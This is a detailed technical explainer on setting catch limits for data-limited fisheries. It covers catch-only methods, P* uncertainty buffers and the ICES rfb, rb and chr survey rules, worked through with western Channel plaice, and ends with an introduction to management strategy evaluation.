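Many fisheries have no data except landings, which people record because they weigh fish to sell them. Landings show how much fish boats took, but not how much they left in the sea. A stock that has yielded 1,000 tonnes a year for decades can probably keep doing so, provided it wasn't shrinking the whole time. Any method based on landings has to account for whether the stock was shrinking, usually by adding a judgement that can't be derived from the landings.

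### A fraction of the average catch

The simplest rule is a US default for stocks with too little data to estimate biomass or fishing mortality. *Technical Guidance On the Use of Precautionary Approaches* (Restrepo, Thompson and colleagues, 1998) tells managers to average the catch over a period when the stock showed no sign of decline, then multiply that average by a fraction that depends on how large they judge the stock to be.

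| Judged size of the stock | Limit, as a share of average catch | Target, as a share of average catch |
|---|---|---|
| Above BMSY | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Below BMSY but not overfished | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Overfished (below a threshold that is never less than half of BMSY) | 0.33 | 0.25 |

If a stock in the middle row has an average catch of 1,000 tonnes, managers would aim for 500 tonnes and treat 670 as the limit. Restrepo and colleagues chose the target fractions to roughly match their rule for better-known stocks, rather than deriving them from catch data, and divided them by 0.75 to get the limits.

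They expected that managers would usually have to judge a stock's size by expert opinion. That judgement matters because moving a stock from the top row to the middle one cuts the permitted catch by a third. They also wanted managers to make better data a priority, so they did not intend the rule to last.

In 2006 Congress required annual catch limits for most federally managed stocks, including those with hardly any data, and some regional councils adopted looser versions of the average-catch rule. *Evaluating methods for setting catch limits in data-limited fisheries* (Carruthers, Punt and colleagues, 2014) reports that the South Atlantic council used either the median or the third-highest landings of the last ten years. The Mid-Atlantic council used the median of the last three years for Atlantic mackerel. Neither council adjusted the figure downward to account for uncertainty about the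 stock. The average was also informative only because it came from a stable period, and a fixed window of recent years may not be stable.

### Depletion-corrected average catch

A new fishery nearly always shrinks its stock, so its early catches include fish that boats can take only once. An average that includes those catches overstates what the stock can sustain. *Depletion-corrected average catch* (MacCall 2009) proposed a way to remove this one-time catch from the average.

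He started from Gulland's formula for the sustainable yield, 0.5 × M × B0, where B0 is the unfished biomass. Fishing the stock down from B0 to half of B0 gives a one-time windfall of 0.5 × B0. Dividing the windfall by the yield gives 1/M, so B0, which is unknown, cancels out. If M is 0.1, the windfall equals ten years of sustainable catch.

MacCall then updated the assumptions. He put BMSY at 40% of B0 and FMSY at c × M, where c is often below 1, so the sustainable yield becomes 0.4 × c × M × B0. If biomass has fallen by a share Δ of its unfished level, the windfall is Δ × B0, or Δ/(0.4 × c × M) years of sustainable yield. The total catch over n years consists of n years of production plus the windfall, which gives:

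sustainable yield = total catch / (n + Δ/(0.4 × c × M))

Suppose boats caught 20,000 tonnes over 20 years, biomass fell by half of its unfished level, M is 0.1 and c is 1. The windfall equals 0.5/0.04, or 12.5, years of sustainable yield. The sustainable yield is therefore 20,000/(20 + 12.5), or about 615 tonnes a year, compared with a raw average of 1,000. About 7,700 of the 20,000 tonnes were windfall. The next table changes one input at a time.

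| Inputs | Windfall, in years of yield | Sustainable yield (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 12.5 | 615 |
| No fall in biomass (Δ = 0) | 0 | 1,000 |
| Δ = 0.2 | 5 | 800 |
| Δ = 0.8 | 20 | 500 |
| M = 0.05 | 25 | 444 |
| M = 0.2 | 6.3 | 762 |
| c = 0.6 | 20.8 | 490 |

Halving M lowers the estimate by 28%, whereas it would halve a limit from the life-history rules. The effect is smaller because M affects only the correction, and the rest of the estimate comes from catches, which people usually know better. Underreporting lowers the estimate proportionally, so if boats hid a fifth of their catch every year, the estimate would be a fifth too low.

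Δ is the hardest input to obtain. Scientists with a reliable index of abundance could probably fit a proper population model instead of using the formula. MacCall suggested asking experienced fishers or other experts, or assuming a value such as 0.5 if nobody can estimate it. He also advised running the calculation thousands of times with inputs drawn from plausible ranges, but warned that the resulting spread still understates the uncertainty. He recommended the method only for species with an M below about 0.2, because the correction becomes small for shorter-lived fish.

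MacCall tried the formula on two stocks with full assessments. One was widow rockfish off the US west coast, an untouched stock that boats began fishing in about 1981. By 1988 the catch had averaged 15,900 tonnes a year. Managers set a quota of 12,100 tonnes for 1989, which they believed was a suitable reduction. With the inputs scientists would have assumed at the time, the formula gives about 7,400 tonnes, and 95% of the random draws fall below 11,400. Managers would therefore have had a warning that the quota was too high, though perhaps not a strong enough one. Later values for M and c lower the result by about a third. One 2007 estimate of MSY was only about 2,000 tonnes, possibly because reproduction had been poor for years.

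The other stock was redfish in the Gulf of Maine. Boats had taken an average of 18,400 tonnes a year from 1934 to 1988, and some reviewers doubted an assessment that put MSY at only 8,951. The formula gave 9,152, which supports the view that much of the historical catch was windfall. But MacCall already knew that the stock was almost gone and could set Δ at 0.95, whereas someone with only the landings would have had to guess its value.

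MacCall warned against using the formula to set catches for a stock that needs rebuilding, because the formula estimates the catch the stock could have sustained at its typical past size. In the invented example, setting Δ to 0.9 gives a catch of 471 tonnes a year. It also implies an unfished biomass of about 11,800 tonnes, of which about 1,180 remain if the stock was unfished at the start. Catching 471 tonnes would remove 40% of the remaining fish in a year, roughly four times the sustainable rate.

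### Depletion-based stock reduction analysis

Depletion-based stock reduction analysis, a related method, does take current stock size into account. It needs a complete catch history from the start of the fishery. Scientists supply M, the ratio of FMSY to M, the ratio of BMSY to B0, and a guess at current biomass as a share of B0. A computer then searches for the value of B0, the unfished biomass, at which the recorded catches would have reduced the stock to that share. If the trial value is too small, the catches wipe out the modelled stock before the present day, and if it is too large, they barely reduce it. The computer repeats the search for many random draws of the inputs.

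The catch limit is FMSY times current biomass. For a stock with an unfished biomass of 15,000 tonnes and an FMSY of 0.1, it would be 750 tonnes if half the biomass remains and 300 if a fifth remains. The limit should fall as the stock declines, but it does so only if somebody notices the decline and changes the guess of how much biomass remains. According to Carruthers and colleagues, the Pacific Fishery Management Council, which manages fisheries off the US west coast, assumed that stocks without assessments were on average at 40% of their unfished biomass. That is a healthy level for many stocks, so the council was assuming that unassessed stocks were generally healthy, which was the most important thing to find out.

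### A buffer that grows with ignorance

US councils calculate an overfishing limit, which is the catch that would result from fishing the current stock at FMSY. They then reduce it to allow for scientific uncertainty. The Pacific council's formula is:

allowed catch = estimated overfishing limit × exp(σ × z)

Here σ measures how far the estimated limit is likely to be from the true one, on a logarithmic scale. P* is the chance of overfishing that managers accept, and z is the point on a standard normal curve with that probability below it. For a P* of 0.45, z is −0.126. The table shows the share of the estimated limit that boats may catch.

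| Accepted chance of overfishing (P*) | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

The formula separates a scientific question from a political one. Scientists choose σ, and the council chooses P*. The formula also quantifies the extra caution that Article 6(2) of the Fish Stocks Agreement requires.

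*A meta-analytic approach to quantifying scientific uncertainty in stock assessments* (Ralston, Punt and colleagues, 2011) estimated σ by comparing successive assessments of 17 well-studied stocks. The error estimated within a single assessment averaged 18% of current biomass, but repeated assessments of the same stock differed by 37%. In fifteen assessments of Pacific whiting, one of the council's best-studied stocks, estimates of its 1985 spawning biomass ranged from 1.2 to 5.9 million tonnes. The 37% corresponds to a σ of 0.36, which Ralston and colleagues considered a lower bound because it leaves out errors in FMSY and in forecasts.

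They also noticed that assessments of poorly known stocks often report less uncertainty than those of well-known ones, because scientists who lack data fix more of the model's inputs in advance. A council that relied on the reported figures would be least cautious about the stocks it knew least about. The council's scientists therefore set minimum values of σ based on data quality. In *Generic solutions for data-limited fishery assessments are not so simple*, Dowling, Smith and colleagues give the earlier value for data-limited stocks as 1.44, four times the figure for well-studied stocks.

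The National Marine Fisheries Service's *NMFS Report 1* (2019) describes newer, higher values that also rise each year as an assessment ages, with the largest effect on less-informed stocks. The value for Category 3, the council's least-informed group, is now 2.0. According to the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *PFMC Decision Document* (2026), scientists applied that value to Pacific sardine for 2026–27. With no new assessment that season, they reused the previous overfishing limit of 4,645 tonnes and increased the buffer, partly because sardine generations are so short that old estimates soon become outdated.

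The draft 2027 limits in the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Harvest Specifications Impact Analysis for 2027-28 Biennium* (2026) fit these values. English sole has an overfishing limit of 4,072 tonnes and an allowed catch of 3,168 tonnes, a ratio of 0.78, which matches a σ of 2 and a P* of 0.45. The ratio for Pacific cod is 0.60, which matches the same σ and a P* of 0.40. The ratio for sablefish is 0.935, which implies a σ of about 0.54 if P* is 0.45, and the implied σ rises to 0.58 in 2028.

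But the buffer is small for the uncertainty it is meant to cover. With a σ of 2, there is about one chance in six that the true limit is less than 14% of the estimate. Yet at a P* of 0.45, the maximum for groundfish, the council cuts the estimate by only 22% and accepts a 45% chance of overfishing. Restrepo and colleagues had recommended a chance of no more than 20% to 30%. At 25%, a stock with a σ of 2 would keep about a quarter of its estimated limit, and few fisheries would accept that without objecting. The size of the buffer depends at least as much on P* as on σ, although raising σ makes a council look cautious.

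### How the methods perform in simulations

Carruthers and colleagues tested these methods on simulated stocks, because nobody can overfish real ones on purpose to test them. They simulated six types of stock, from short-lived butterfish to long-lived rockfish, and gave each 50 years of fishing history. Then they applied 21 methods and four reference cases for another 30 to 50 years, setting a new catch limit every three years. They ran 10,000 simulations of each stock type for each method, and added realistic errors to the catches, M and the other inputs. MacCall, an inventor of the methods, co-wrote the study.

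The table gives the percentage of future years with overfishing, meaning years in which F exceeded FMSY. "Low" stocks started below half of BMSY, and "moderate" stocks between half of BMSY and BMSY.

| Method | Mackerel, low | Mackerel, moderate | Rockfish, low | Rockfish, moderate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-highest catch of the last 10 years | 93 | 76 | 97 | 90 |
| Median catch of the last 10 years | 89 | 63 | 95 | 83 |
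| Depletion-corrected average catch, stock assumed at 40% of B0, times 0.834 | 77 | 13 | 36 | 1 |
| Stock reduction analysis, same assumption and buffer | 81 | 22 | 38 | 3 |
| Stock reduction analysis with regular rough estimates of depletion, cautious setting | 13 | 22 | 5 | 8 |
| Half of M times a rough biomass estimate, times 0.75 | 27 | 17 | 14 | 11 |

The average-catch rules did worst by a wide margin. For low mackerel stocks, repeating the last year's catch led to overfishing in 82% of years, though this was still less often than under the third-highest rule. These rules can't correct themselves, because if the limit is too high, boats catch more, and the higher catches raise the next limit.

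The corrected methods did well when the stock was near the assumed 40% and badly when it was much lower, especially for mackerel. The 0.834 buffer, which the council's formula gives for a σ of 1.44 and a P* of 0.45, couldn't make up for a wrong assumption about the size of the stock. Safety for moderate rockfish also meant giving up much of the catch. The depletion-corrected average produced only 27% of the best achievable catch, while the rule using a rough biomass estimate produced 56%.

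Only methods that received new information about the stock did reasonably well at both starting levels. Carruthers and colleagues gave the estimates of depletion and biomass large errors, but this information still helped more than a clever formula. A fishery with only landings has no source for such updates, so these results mostly support starting to collect them.

Butterfish were an exception, often recovering from depletion under average-catch rules, because the size of such a short-lived stock depends more on good and bad years for young fish than on the catch. But the depletion-based methods were never meant for a species with such high natural mortality.

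### Why catches fall

Catches can drop from 1,000 tonnes to 500 because half the fish are gone, because a cannery closed, or because the government halved the quota. The catch record looks the same in all three cases. An analyst who attributes the drop to scarcity might set Δ at 0.8 in MacCall's formula, while one who attributes it to the quota might set it at 0.2. In the invented example, where the total catch was 20,000 tonnes, the first analyst would recommend 500 tonnes and the second 800.

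The central objection to catch-only methods is that catches can fall for reasons other than depletion. If strict rules reduce the catch and analysts read the reduction as depletion, they mistake good management for failure. Mistakes of this kind occur in published research. Dowling and colleagues criticise a 2018 study that combined the catches of more than 200 Australian fisheries and inferred that the fisheries were in decline. The study acknowledged that changes in management and the environment could also have lowered catches, but did not account for them.

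Defenders reply that catch records are more informative than this suggests. Their best-known evidence is *A simple method for estimating MSY from catch and resilience*, which describes a method that needs only catches, the resilience of the species and simple assumptions about how depleted the stock was in the first and last years. The method's estimates agreed very well with 146 MSY values from full assessments.

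That is good evidence about MSY but much weaker evidence about the current state of a stock. A long catch history narrows the plausible range for a stock's productivity, since a stock that has supported catches of 1,000 tonnes a year for 50 years is unlikely to have an MSY of 50 tonnes. It doesn't show how many fish are left. Carruthers and colleagues also object to such comparisons because full assessments can share the simpler methods' assumptions and stocks with assessments may differ from those without. Scientists tend to assess valuable stocks, which boats fish harder or governments regulate more closely.

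The defenders also make a practical argument, that applying one simple method to many stocks is better than having no assessment and no management. Dowling and colleagues largely accept this. They object to careless use, for example when an outside expert recommends a method for one species in a developing country and officials then apply it to all the others. They want a method that suits the fishery, and a buffer in the rule that turns the method's result into a catch limit. Based on the simulations, a depletion-corrected average with a substantial buffer is a defensible provisional limit for a long-lived stock that nobody has reason to think is badly depleted, but a recent average with no correction is hard to defend except for a very short-lived species.

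### Adding fish lengths to the catch record

ICES has a cruder rule for its categories 5 and 6, which keeps the advised catch constant except for a 20% precautionary cut every three years. The cuts continue even if the stock is thriving, may come too slowly if it is overfished, and can never be reversed. At a 2025 workshop, Amaro and colleagues worked on two replacements for categories 4 to 6. Both combine catches with the lengths of the fish caught, which fisheries can measure at the dock without a research survey.

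One method is a simple rule based on trends in the catch and in the average length of the fish caught. When fishing pressure rises, fewer fish live long enough to grow large, so average length tends to fall. If catches and average length both rise, boats are taking more with less pressure, so the stock has probably grown. If both fall, it has probably shrunk. Every two years, the rule cuts the advised catch by 20% if either trend is downward, or raises it by 10% if at least one is upward and neither is downward. Regardless of the trends, it raises the advised catch by 10% if average length is more than 10% above a reference length, and cuts it by 20% if average length is more than 10% below. The first catch under the rule can be no higher than the 40th percentile of past catches.

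In simulations of 29 stocks over 100 years, the long-term risk of falling below the biomass limit was around 5% for most stocks that started above half of BMSY, and higher for more depleted stocks. The new rule reduced the risk faster and further than the current ICES approach for turbot and herring, and by about the same amount for anglerfish and pollack.

The rule only partly answers the objection about falling catches. If a cannery closes, catches drop and fish get longer, but the rule still cuts the advised catch by 20% unless the fish are well above the reference length. This error protects the stock but would leave the industry with a smaller catch than necessary. The rule is also sensitive to noise because it fits a straight line to three years of data, and the slope of that line depends only on the first and last years. Using five years lowered both the risk and the long-term catch.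 Some real length samples cover only part of a stock's area or only some types of gear, which would distort the advice however many years of data the rule used.

The other replacement is a version of SPiCT, a surplus production model that normally needs a survey or other index of abundance. This version instead uses fishing mortality estimated from the lengths of the fish. These estimates lag because today's lengths reflect fishing in earlier years. In one simulation, the model followed relative biomass well once scientists shifted the length-based series by six years, but its estimates of fishing mortality were still inaccurate. They chose six years using the simulated stock's true history, which they wouldn't know for a real stock.

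The workshop did not expect either approach to be ready for the mid-2026 advice, but thought 2027 might be feasible. Few scientists have time for the work, and no one has compiled an international list of the length data that exist for these stocks. ICES may get more length data once a new rule is in place, because stocks with representative data could move into a redefined category 4, where the advised catch could rise again. Fleets would then have a reason to let their catch be measured.

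## Setting catch limits from a survey and fish lengths

A survey that fishes the same grounds in the same way every year can show whether a stock is growing or shrinking, which landings cannot. It produces a biomass index, a relative measure of stock size. For plaice in the western English Channel, the index is the weight of plaice that the survey catches per hour. An index of 2 means there is roughly twice the weight of fish in the sea as an index of 1, but nobody can convert either figure into tonnes. Scientists therefore can't multiply the index by FMSY to get a catch limit. Instead they adjust the previous catch up or down, or they choose a ratio of catch to index and keep that ratio fixed.

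ICES sets catch limits this way for its category 3 stocks, which made up 55% of its data-limited stocks in 2020 (Fischer, De Oliveira and colleagues, 2022, *Exploring a relative harvest rate strategy for moderately data-limited fisheries management*). Some of these stocks have enough data for scientists to try a model, but the model does not converge on an answer or its uncertainty is too large to accept.

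### The "2 over 3" rule

Under its 2012 framework for data-limited stocks, ICES normally used this rule for category 3:

new advice = previous advice × (mean index of the latest two years / mean index of the three years before)

ICES capped the change at 20% in either direction. It could also apply a "precautionary buffer", a further cut of 20%, if the stock seemed to be in poor condition. The largest possible cut in one step was therefore 36%.

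Averaging over several years keeps one odd survey from moving the advice too much, but it also delays the response. The rule compares a stock only with its own recent past, so it has no target, which Fischer, De Oliveira and colleagues criticised in *Using a genetic algorithm to optimize a data-limited catch rule*. If boats have overfished a stock and it then stays small but steady, the ratio is 1 and the advice doesn't change.

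Applying the rule every year also counts the same change several times. Suppose an index drops from 100 to 50 in one year and stays there. Without the cap, the yearly ratios would be 0.75, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.75 before returning to 1, and the advised catch would fall to 17% of its old level although half the stock remains. With the cap, it would fall to 41%. ICES usually gave advice for category 3 stocks every second year, which reduces the problem, but it revised the plaice advice annually.

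### Plaice advice from 2015 to 2022

ICES's *Plaice (Pleuronectes platessa) in Division 7.e (western English Channel)* (2025) lists the advised catch for each year and its stated basis. The table compares the changes in that advice with the changes the 2 over 3 rule gives when applied to the survey series ICES published in 2024. Advice for 2016 came out in 2015 and could use surveys up to 2014, and later years follow the same pattern.

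| Advice for | Survey ratio | Change under the capped rule | Actual change | Advised catch (tonnes) | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | – | – | – | 1,885 | MSY, using FMSY |
| 2016 | 2.14 | +20% | +20% | 2,262 | Precautionary, rise of no more than 20% |
| 2017 | 1.93 | +20% | +20% | 2,714 | Precautionary, rise of no more than 20% |
| 2018 | 1.05 | +5% | +20% | 3,257 | Precautionary, rise of no more than 20% |
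| 2019 | 0.78 | −20% | +12% | 3,648 | Precautionary |
| 2020 | 0.70 | −20% | −25% | 2,721 | Precautionary |
| 2021 | 0.67 | −20% | −20% | 2,177 | Precautionary |
| 2022 | 0.57 | −20% | −20% | 1,742 | Precautionary |

The index peaked at 2.18 in 2014, but the advised catch kept rising until 2019. Between 2015 and 2019, the advised catch nearly doubled while the index fell by more than half.

The 2 over 3 rule accounts for only part of this. The 1,885 tonnes for 2015 came from an estimate of FMSY. Applying the rule to the survey index reproduces the advice for 2016, 2017, 2021 and 2022, but not for 2018 to 2020, when ICES probably used a different measure of stock size or an earlier version of the index. The 25% cut for 2020 is larger than the cap allows, so it probably included the precautionary buffer.

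Even so, when the rule is applied strictly to this survey, its advice lags behind the index. Starting from 1,885 tonnes, the advice would have peaked at about 2,850 tonnes for 2018, four years after the index peaked, when the index had fallen to about half its peak. The advice would then have fallen by 20% a year to about 1,170 tonnes for 2022, a third less than ICES actually advised. Some of the delay comes from using two-year-old surveys, and the rest from the five-year comparison and the cap.

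Boats caught about 2,100 tonnes in 2019, below the advised maximum of 3,648 tonnes, so by then the advice was not limiting the catch.

### The rfb rule

ICES developed several replacements for the 2 over 3 rule at a series of workshops. ICES's *Tenth Workshop on the Development of Quantitative Assessment Methodologies* (2020) sets them out with default values, some of which ICES has since changed. The main one is the rfb rule, named after three of its terms:

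new advice = previous advice × r × f × b × m

The advice lasts for two years. ICES first used the rule for western Channel plaice in its advice for 2023 and 2024. Fischer (2025) works through the calculation in *cat3advice*, a software guide.

The trend, r, is the old 2 over 3 ratio and is unrelated to the growth rate r in the Schaefer model. The plaice index averaged 0.81 in 2020 and 2021 and 1.10 in the three years before, so r was 0.74.

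The length ratio, f, supplies the target that the old rule lacked. It is the average length of the fish in the catch divided by a reference length, the average scientists would expect if F equalled M. Heavy fishing lowers the average length, so f drops below 1.

The reference length follows from how fish grow and die. Fish grow towards a maximum average length, L∞, and the remaining gap shrinks at a constant rate, k. If boats start to catch fish at a length Lc, then t years later a surviving fish is L∞ − (L∞ − Lc) × e^(−kt) long. Fishing and natural causes together kill fish at the rate Z = F + M, so only a share e^(−Zt) of them survive that long. Averaging over all the survivors gives:

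average length = L∞ − (L∞ − Lc) × Z/(Z + k)

If F equals M, then Z is 2M. If M is also 1.5 times k, a common assumption, then Z is 3k and the fraction Z/(Z + k) is three quarters. The average length becomes:

reference length = 0.75Lc + 0.25L∞

The average fish in the catch should have grown a quarter of the way from the length at first capture to the maximum. For plaice, Fischer uses 264 mm for Lc and 585 mm for L∞, so the reference length is 198 + 146, or 344 mm. The average length in the catch in 2021 was 319 mm, so f is 319/344, or 0.93.

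Lc is the shortest length class in the catch with at least half as many fish as the most common class. Scientists leave shorter fish out of the average because nets catch them erratically. Since Lc varies from year to year, Fischer recommends pooling several years of data.

The size of f is a poor guide to how much boats are overfishing. In the formula above, an average length of 319 mm implies that F was about twice M, but f reduces the advice by only 7%. The rule makes up for this by repetition, since f cuts the advice again if the fish are still too short two years later.

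The biomass safeguard, b, cuts the advice further when the stock is small. It equals 1 while the latest index is above a trigger value; otherwise it is the index divided by the trigger. By default, the trigger is 1.4 times the lowest recorded index. ICES took this factor from its practice for well-studied stocks, where the lowest observed biomass can serve as a limit when nothing better is available. The 1.4 is a margin for error. If scientists estimate a stock at 1.4 times the limit, with an error of about 20%, there is roughly a 5% chance that the stock is below it.

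The lowest plaice index was 0.28, in 2007, so the trigger was 0.39. The 2021 index was 1.03, well above the trigger, so b was 1. Any limit based on a stock's own past depends on when the record began. The plaice survey began in 2003, when ICES was already calling for fishing mortality to be at least halved, so the trigger was probably too low. The index could have fallen another 60% from its 2021 level before the safeguard took effect. When scientists later tuned a rule to this stock, they raised the factor from 1.4 to 3.7.

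The multiplier, m, is set to keep the risk of the stock falling below its biomass limit at 5% or less. It is 0.95 for stocks with a k below 0.2 a year and 0.90 for those between 0.2 and 0.32. In 2020, ICES had proposed 0.8 for the second group.

Fischer points out that a multiplier of 0.95 has the same effect as a longer reference length, so it doesn't keep shrinking the advice by 5% each time indefinitely. For plaice, it effectively raises the reference length from 344 mm to 362 mm (344 divided by 0.95). If the index is steady and above the trigger, the rule stops cutting the advice once the average fish reaches 362 mm.

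Finally, the advice may rise by no more than 20% or fall by no more than 30% from the previous advice. Like Caddy's scheme, this allows larger cuts than increases. After a full cut, returning to the original level takes two full increases, or four years.

These limits apply only while b is 1, so that they can't delay cuts that a depleted stock needs. In 2024, for example, plaice in the Bristol Channel and northern Celtic Sea were below their trigger and had an r of 0.55. According to figures from ICES, the trend alone would have cut the previous advice of 402 tonnes to about 220, whereas the 30% limit would have kept it at 281. But the exemption also removes the limit on increases, so if the index jumps, the advice can rise by more than 20% while the stock is still below its trigger, which is a strange result for a precautionary rule.

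### The plaice calculation for 2023 and 2024

The previous advice, for 2022, was 1,742 tonnes. Multiplying the terms gives:

1,742 × 0.74 × 0.93 × 1 × 0.95 = 1,134 tonnes

Fischer calculates with unrounded figures, which give a slightly lower result than the rounded ones shown here. The result is 35% below the previous advice, so the 30% limit on decreases raises it to 1,219 tonnes. At a discard rate of 27%, fishers could land about 890 tonnes of that. The old rule, with its 20% cap, would have given 1,394 tonnes.

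The limit made the choice of multiplier irrelevant in this case. Fischer's example assumes a k of 0.1, which gives a multiplier of 0.95, although ICES's workshop had listed plaice among the medium-growing species. A multiplier of 0.90 would have given 1,074 tonnes and one of 0.8 would have given 955, but the limit would have raised either figure to 1,219.

Of the 1,219 tonnes, ICES expected boats to take 1,104 in the western Channel and the rest in the eastern Channel, where some of the mature fish migrate early in the year. Governments set the 2024 legal limit for the western Channel at 1,083 tonnes.

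### The rb rule, for stocks without length data

If nobody has reliable lengths from the catch, the rfb rule loses f, and with it the only term that has a target. What remains is the rb rule:

new advice = previous advice × r × b × m

Here m is 0.5 for every stock, whatever its growth rate. For plaice, the calculation gives 643 tonnes, which the 30% limit again raises to 1,219 tonnes.

This rule does apply the multiplier again each time, because it has no target at which the cuts would stop. If the plaice index stayed steady, the advice would fall by 30% every two years, from 1,742 tonnes to about 290 after ten years. The average index would have to double between one period and the next for the advice to stay the same. Fischer describes the rule as a last resort.

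The rb rule can also leave a fleet worse off than it would be without a survey. Under ICES's rule for stocks with only landings, the catch advice falls by 20% every three years. After six years, the advice for a steady stock would be at 34% of its original level with a survey but no lengths, and at 64% with only landings. Starting to measure fish is usually a better response than giving up the survey.

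### The chr rule, for a constant harvest rate

The chr rule does not start from the previous advice. It sets the catch as a fixed ratio of the index:

new advice = latest index × target harvest rate × b × m

The harvest rate is the catch divided by the index. To set the target, scientists average the harvest rates from past years in which the average fish was longer than the reference length, which suggests light fishing. They do this only once, so the rule needs no new length data afterwards. The default multiplier of 0.5 in effect halves the target. ICES updates the advice every year. The limits of +20% and −30% also apply here while b is 1.

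ICES used an earlier version of this rule, from the 2012 framework, for stocks including blue ling and greater silver smelt. Scientists chose the reference years for those stocks largely by judgement, picking periods when the harvest rate looked stable or the index was steady or rising. Using fish lengths to choose the years is less arbitrary.

Fischer and colleagues see two advantages in a fixed harvest rate. It doesn't carry old mistakes forward, because each calculation starts afresh from the latest index, and it can respond faster than a rule that follows a five-year trend. Its weakness is that the range of good target values can be narrow, and a wrong value can do lasting damage.

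The average plaice was shorter than 344 mm in every year from 2014 to 2021, so there were no reference years and no target. To demonstrate the rule, Fischer uses an artificial reference length of 330 mm. The average exceeded that length in 2016 and 2019, when the harvest rates were 1,937 and 2,487 tonnes per unit of index, so the target is their mean, 2,212. The rule then gives 1.03 × 2,212 × 1 × 0.5, or 1,138 tonnes, which the limit raises to 1,219 tonnes.

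Raising the reference length to 335 mm removes 2016, leaves only 2019, and increases the target by 12%, even though a higher reference length should make the rule stricter. A target based on one or two years is little better than a guess, even if a systematic procedure produced it.

### Choosing a rule

Scientists should first try to fit a surplus production model such as SPiCT. ICES's workshop would accept the result only if it passes several checks. For example, the confidence intervals for current biomass and fishing mortality, relative to their MSY values, should each span no more than a factor of ten, and adding new years of data should not consistently shift the estimates in one direction. If no model passes, the choice of method depends mainly on growth rate and length data.

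| Growth rate k (per year) | Data besides the index | Rule | Default multiplier | New advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2, such as redfish and ling | Lengths in the current catch | rfb | 0.95 | Every two years |
| 0.2 to 0.32, such as red mullet | Lengths in the current catch | rfb | 0.90 | Every two years |
| 0.32 to 0.45, such as brill and whiting | Lengths from past years, some with light fishing | chr | 0.5 | Every year |
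| Below 0.45 | No reliable lengths | rb | 0.5 | Every two years |
| 0.45 or more | A survey shortly before the fishing season, if possible | Rules for short-lived species | Varies | Every year |

A fish with a k of 0.1 takes about seven years to grow half the remaining distance to its maximum length, and one with a k of 0.45 takes about 18 months. The rules depend on growth because in simulations the rfb rule worked reasonably well for slow and medium growers but often let fast-growing stocks collapse. In a fast-growing stock, most of the fish behind a five-year trend have died by the time the trend changes direction.

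For short-lived species, the best option is a harvest rate that scientists have tested on that stock. If they know too little for that, they can use a "1 over 2" rule, which multiplies the previous catch advice by the latest index divided by the mean index of the two years before. The rule can raise or lower the advice by at most 80%. ICES's workshop called this rule provisional and wanted a better approach to replace it within ten years, because using it for longer could mean losing a lot of catch. None of the other rules has such a deadline.

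Scientists who want to depart from any of the defaults are supposed to support the change with simulations of the particular stock.

### The inputs most likely to mislead

Fischer and colleagues report that the survey trend, r, largely determines the catch advice from the rfb rule. If each year's index has a random error of 20%, then r, the ratio of a two-year mean to a three-year mean, has an error of about 18%, even when the stock hasn't changed. In about one year in three, r would be off by more than that. In the plaice series, the index rose from 0.60 to 1.03 in 2021 and fell back to 0.76 a year later, which looks more like noise than real changes in the stock.

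Lengths can mislead more systematically. A low average length may mean that boats have removed the old fish, or that many young fish have just joined the stock. The plaice data probably contain an example of the latter.

| Year | Average length in the catch (mm) | Biomass index | Harvest rate (catch / index) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 311 | 2.18 | 1,204 |
| 2015 | 323 | 1.71 | 1,575 |
| 2016 | 333 | 1.36 | 1,937 |
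| 2017 | 327 | 1.33 | 2,213 |
| 2018 | 327 | 1.13 | 2,218 |
| 2019 | 340 | 0.84 | 2,487 |
| 2020 | 322 | 0.60 | 3,149 |
| 2021 | 319 | 1.03 | 1,570 |

The fish were shortest in 2014, the year with the lowest harvest rate of the eight, so length did not reflect fishing pressure alone. Discards more than tripled between 2013 and 2014, which fits a large generation of small fish entering the catch. As that generation grew, the average length mostly rose until 2019, even though boats were taking a growing share of a shrinking stock. The chr example used 2019 as a year of light fishing, although its harvest rate was the second highest in the table. The rfb rule is less exposed to this error because r would have lowered the catch advice as the index fell.

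Discards also affect the average length directly, since boats tend to throw back small fish. The 2023 advice was based on an estimate of 211 tonnes of plaice discards in 2021, which ICES later revised to 1,677 tonnes. If the length data were missing that many small fish, the true average was below 319 mm and f should have been lower. Even then, the 30% limit would have kept the advice at 1,219 tonnes.

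The reference length depends on the assumed ratio of M to k, which scientists seldom know for a data-limited stock. With a ratio of 1 instead of 1.5, the plaice reference length would be 371 mm and f would be 0.86. With a ratio of 2, the length would be 328 mm and f would be 0.97. Scientists set the reference length, like Lc and the index trigger, in the first year and then keep it. This prevents the standard from being lowered as the stock declines, but an early mistake also remains until someone reviews the rule.

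Both rfb and rb multiply the previous advice, which may be very different from what boats actually catch. When the gap is large, ICES's guidelines allow scientists to start from the average of recent catches instead. For plaice, the three-year average was 1,865 tonnes on the figures available at the time. Starting from that would have given 1,213 tonnes before the limit and 1,305 after it. The correction is sensible, but it would have raised the advice while the stock's index was falling.

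## Testing a rule by simulation before relying on it

Many of the numbers in ICES's survey rules, including the multipliers of 0.95 and 0.5, come from simulations. In a management strategy evaluation (MSE), scientists run the whole procedure, from survey to catch limit to catch, on simulated stocks and count how often it fails.

### How an evaluation works

Scientists first build the model stocks, known as operating models. They don't know the real stock's steepness, growth or fishing history exactly, so they build versions that span the plausible values. In each version the computer tracks the true biomass, which nobody can measure at sea.

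The computer then generates the data scientists would have had, such as a survey index and fish lengths, and adds random errors. The rule turns these data into a catch limit, the model boats take the catch, and the stock grows or shrinks. The next survey samples whatever is left, so an error in one year's limit affects the data for later years.

Suppose the invented stock, with an unfished biomass of 100,000 tonnes and a growth rate r of 0.4, is down to 30,000 tonnes. It produces a surplus of 8,400 tonnes that year, and the rule allows boats to take 20% of the biomass estimated by the survey. If the survey reads 20% too high, the estimate is 36,000 tonnes, the catch limit is 7,200 and the stock grows to 31,200 the next year. If the survey reads 20% too low, the limit is 4,800 tonnes and the stock grows to 33,600. The computer simulates several decades this way, with new random errors each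 year, and repeats the whole run hundreds of times.

ICES considers a rule precautionary if the chance of spawning biomass being below its limit is at most 5%. 500 runs of 50 years make 25,000 model years, so biomass can be below the limit in at most 1,250 of them.

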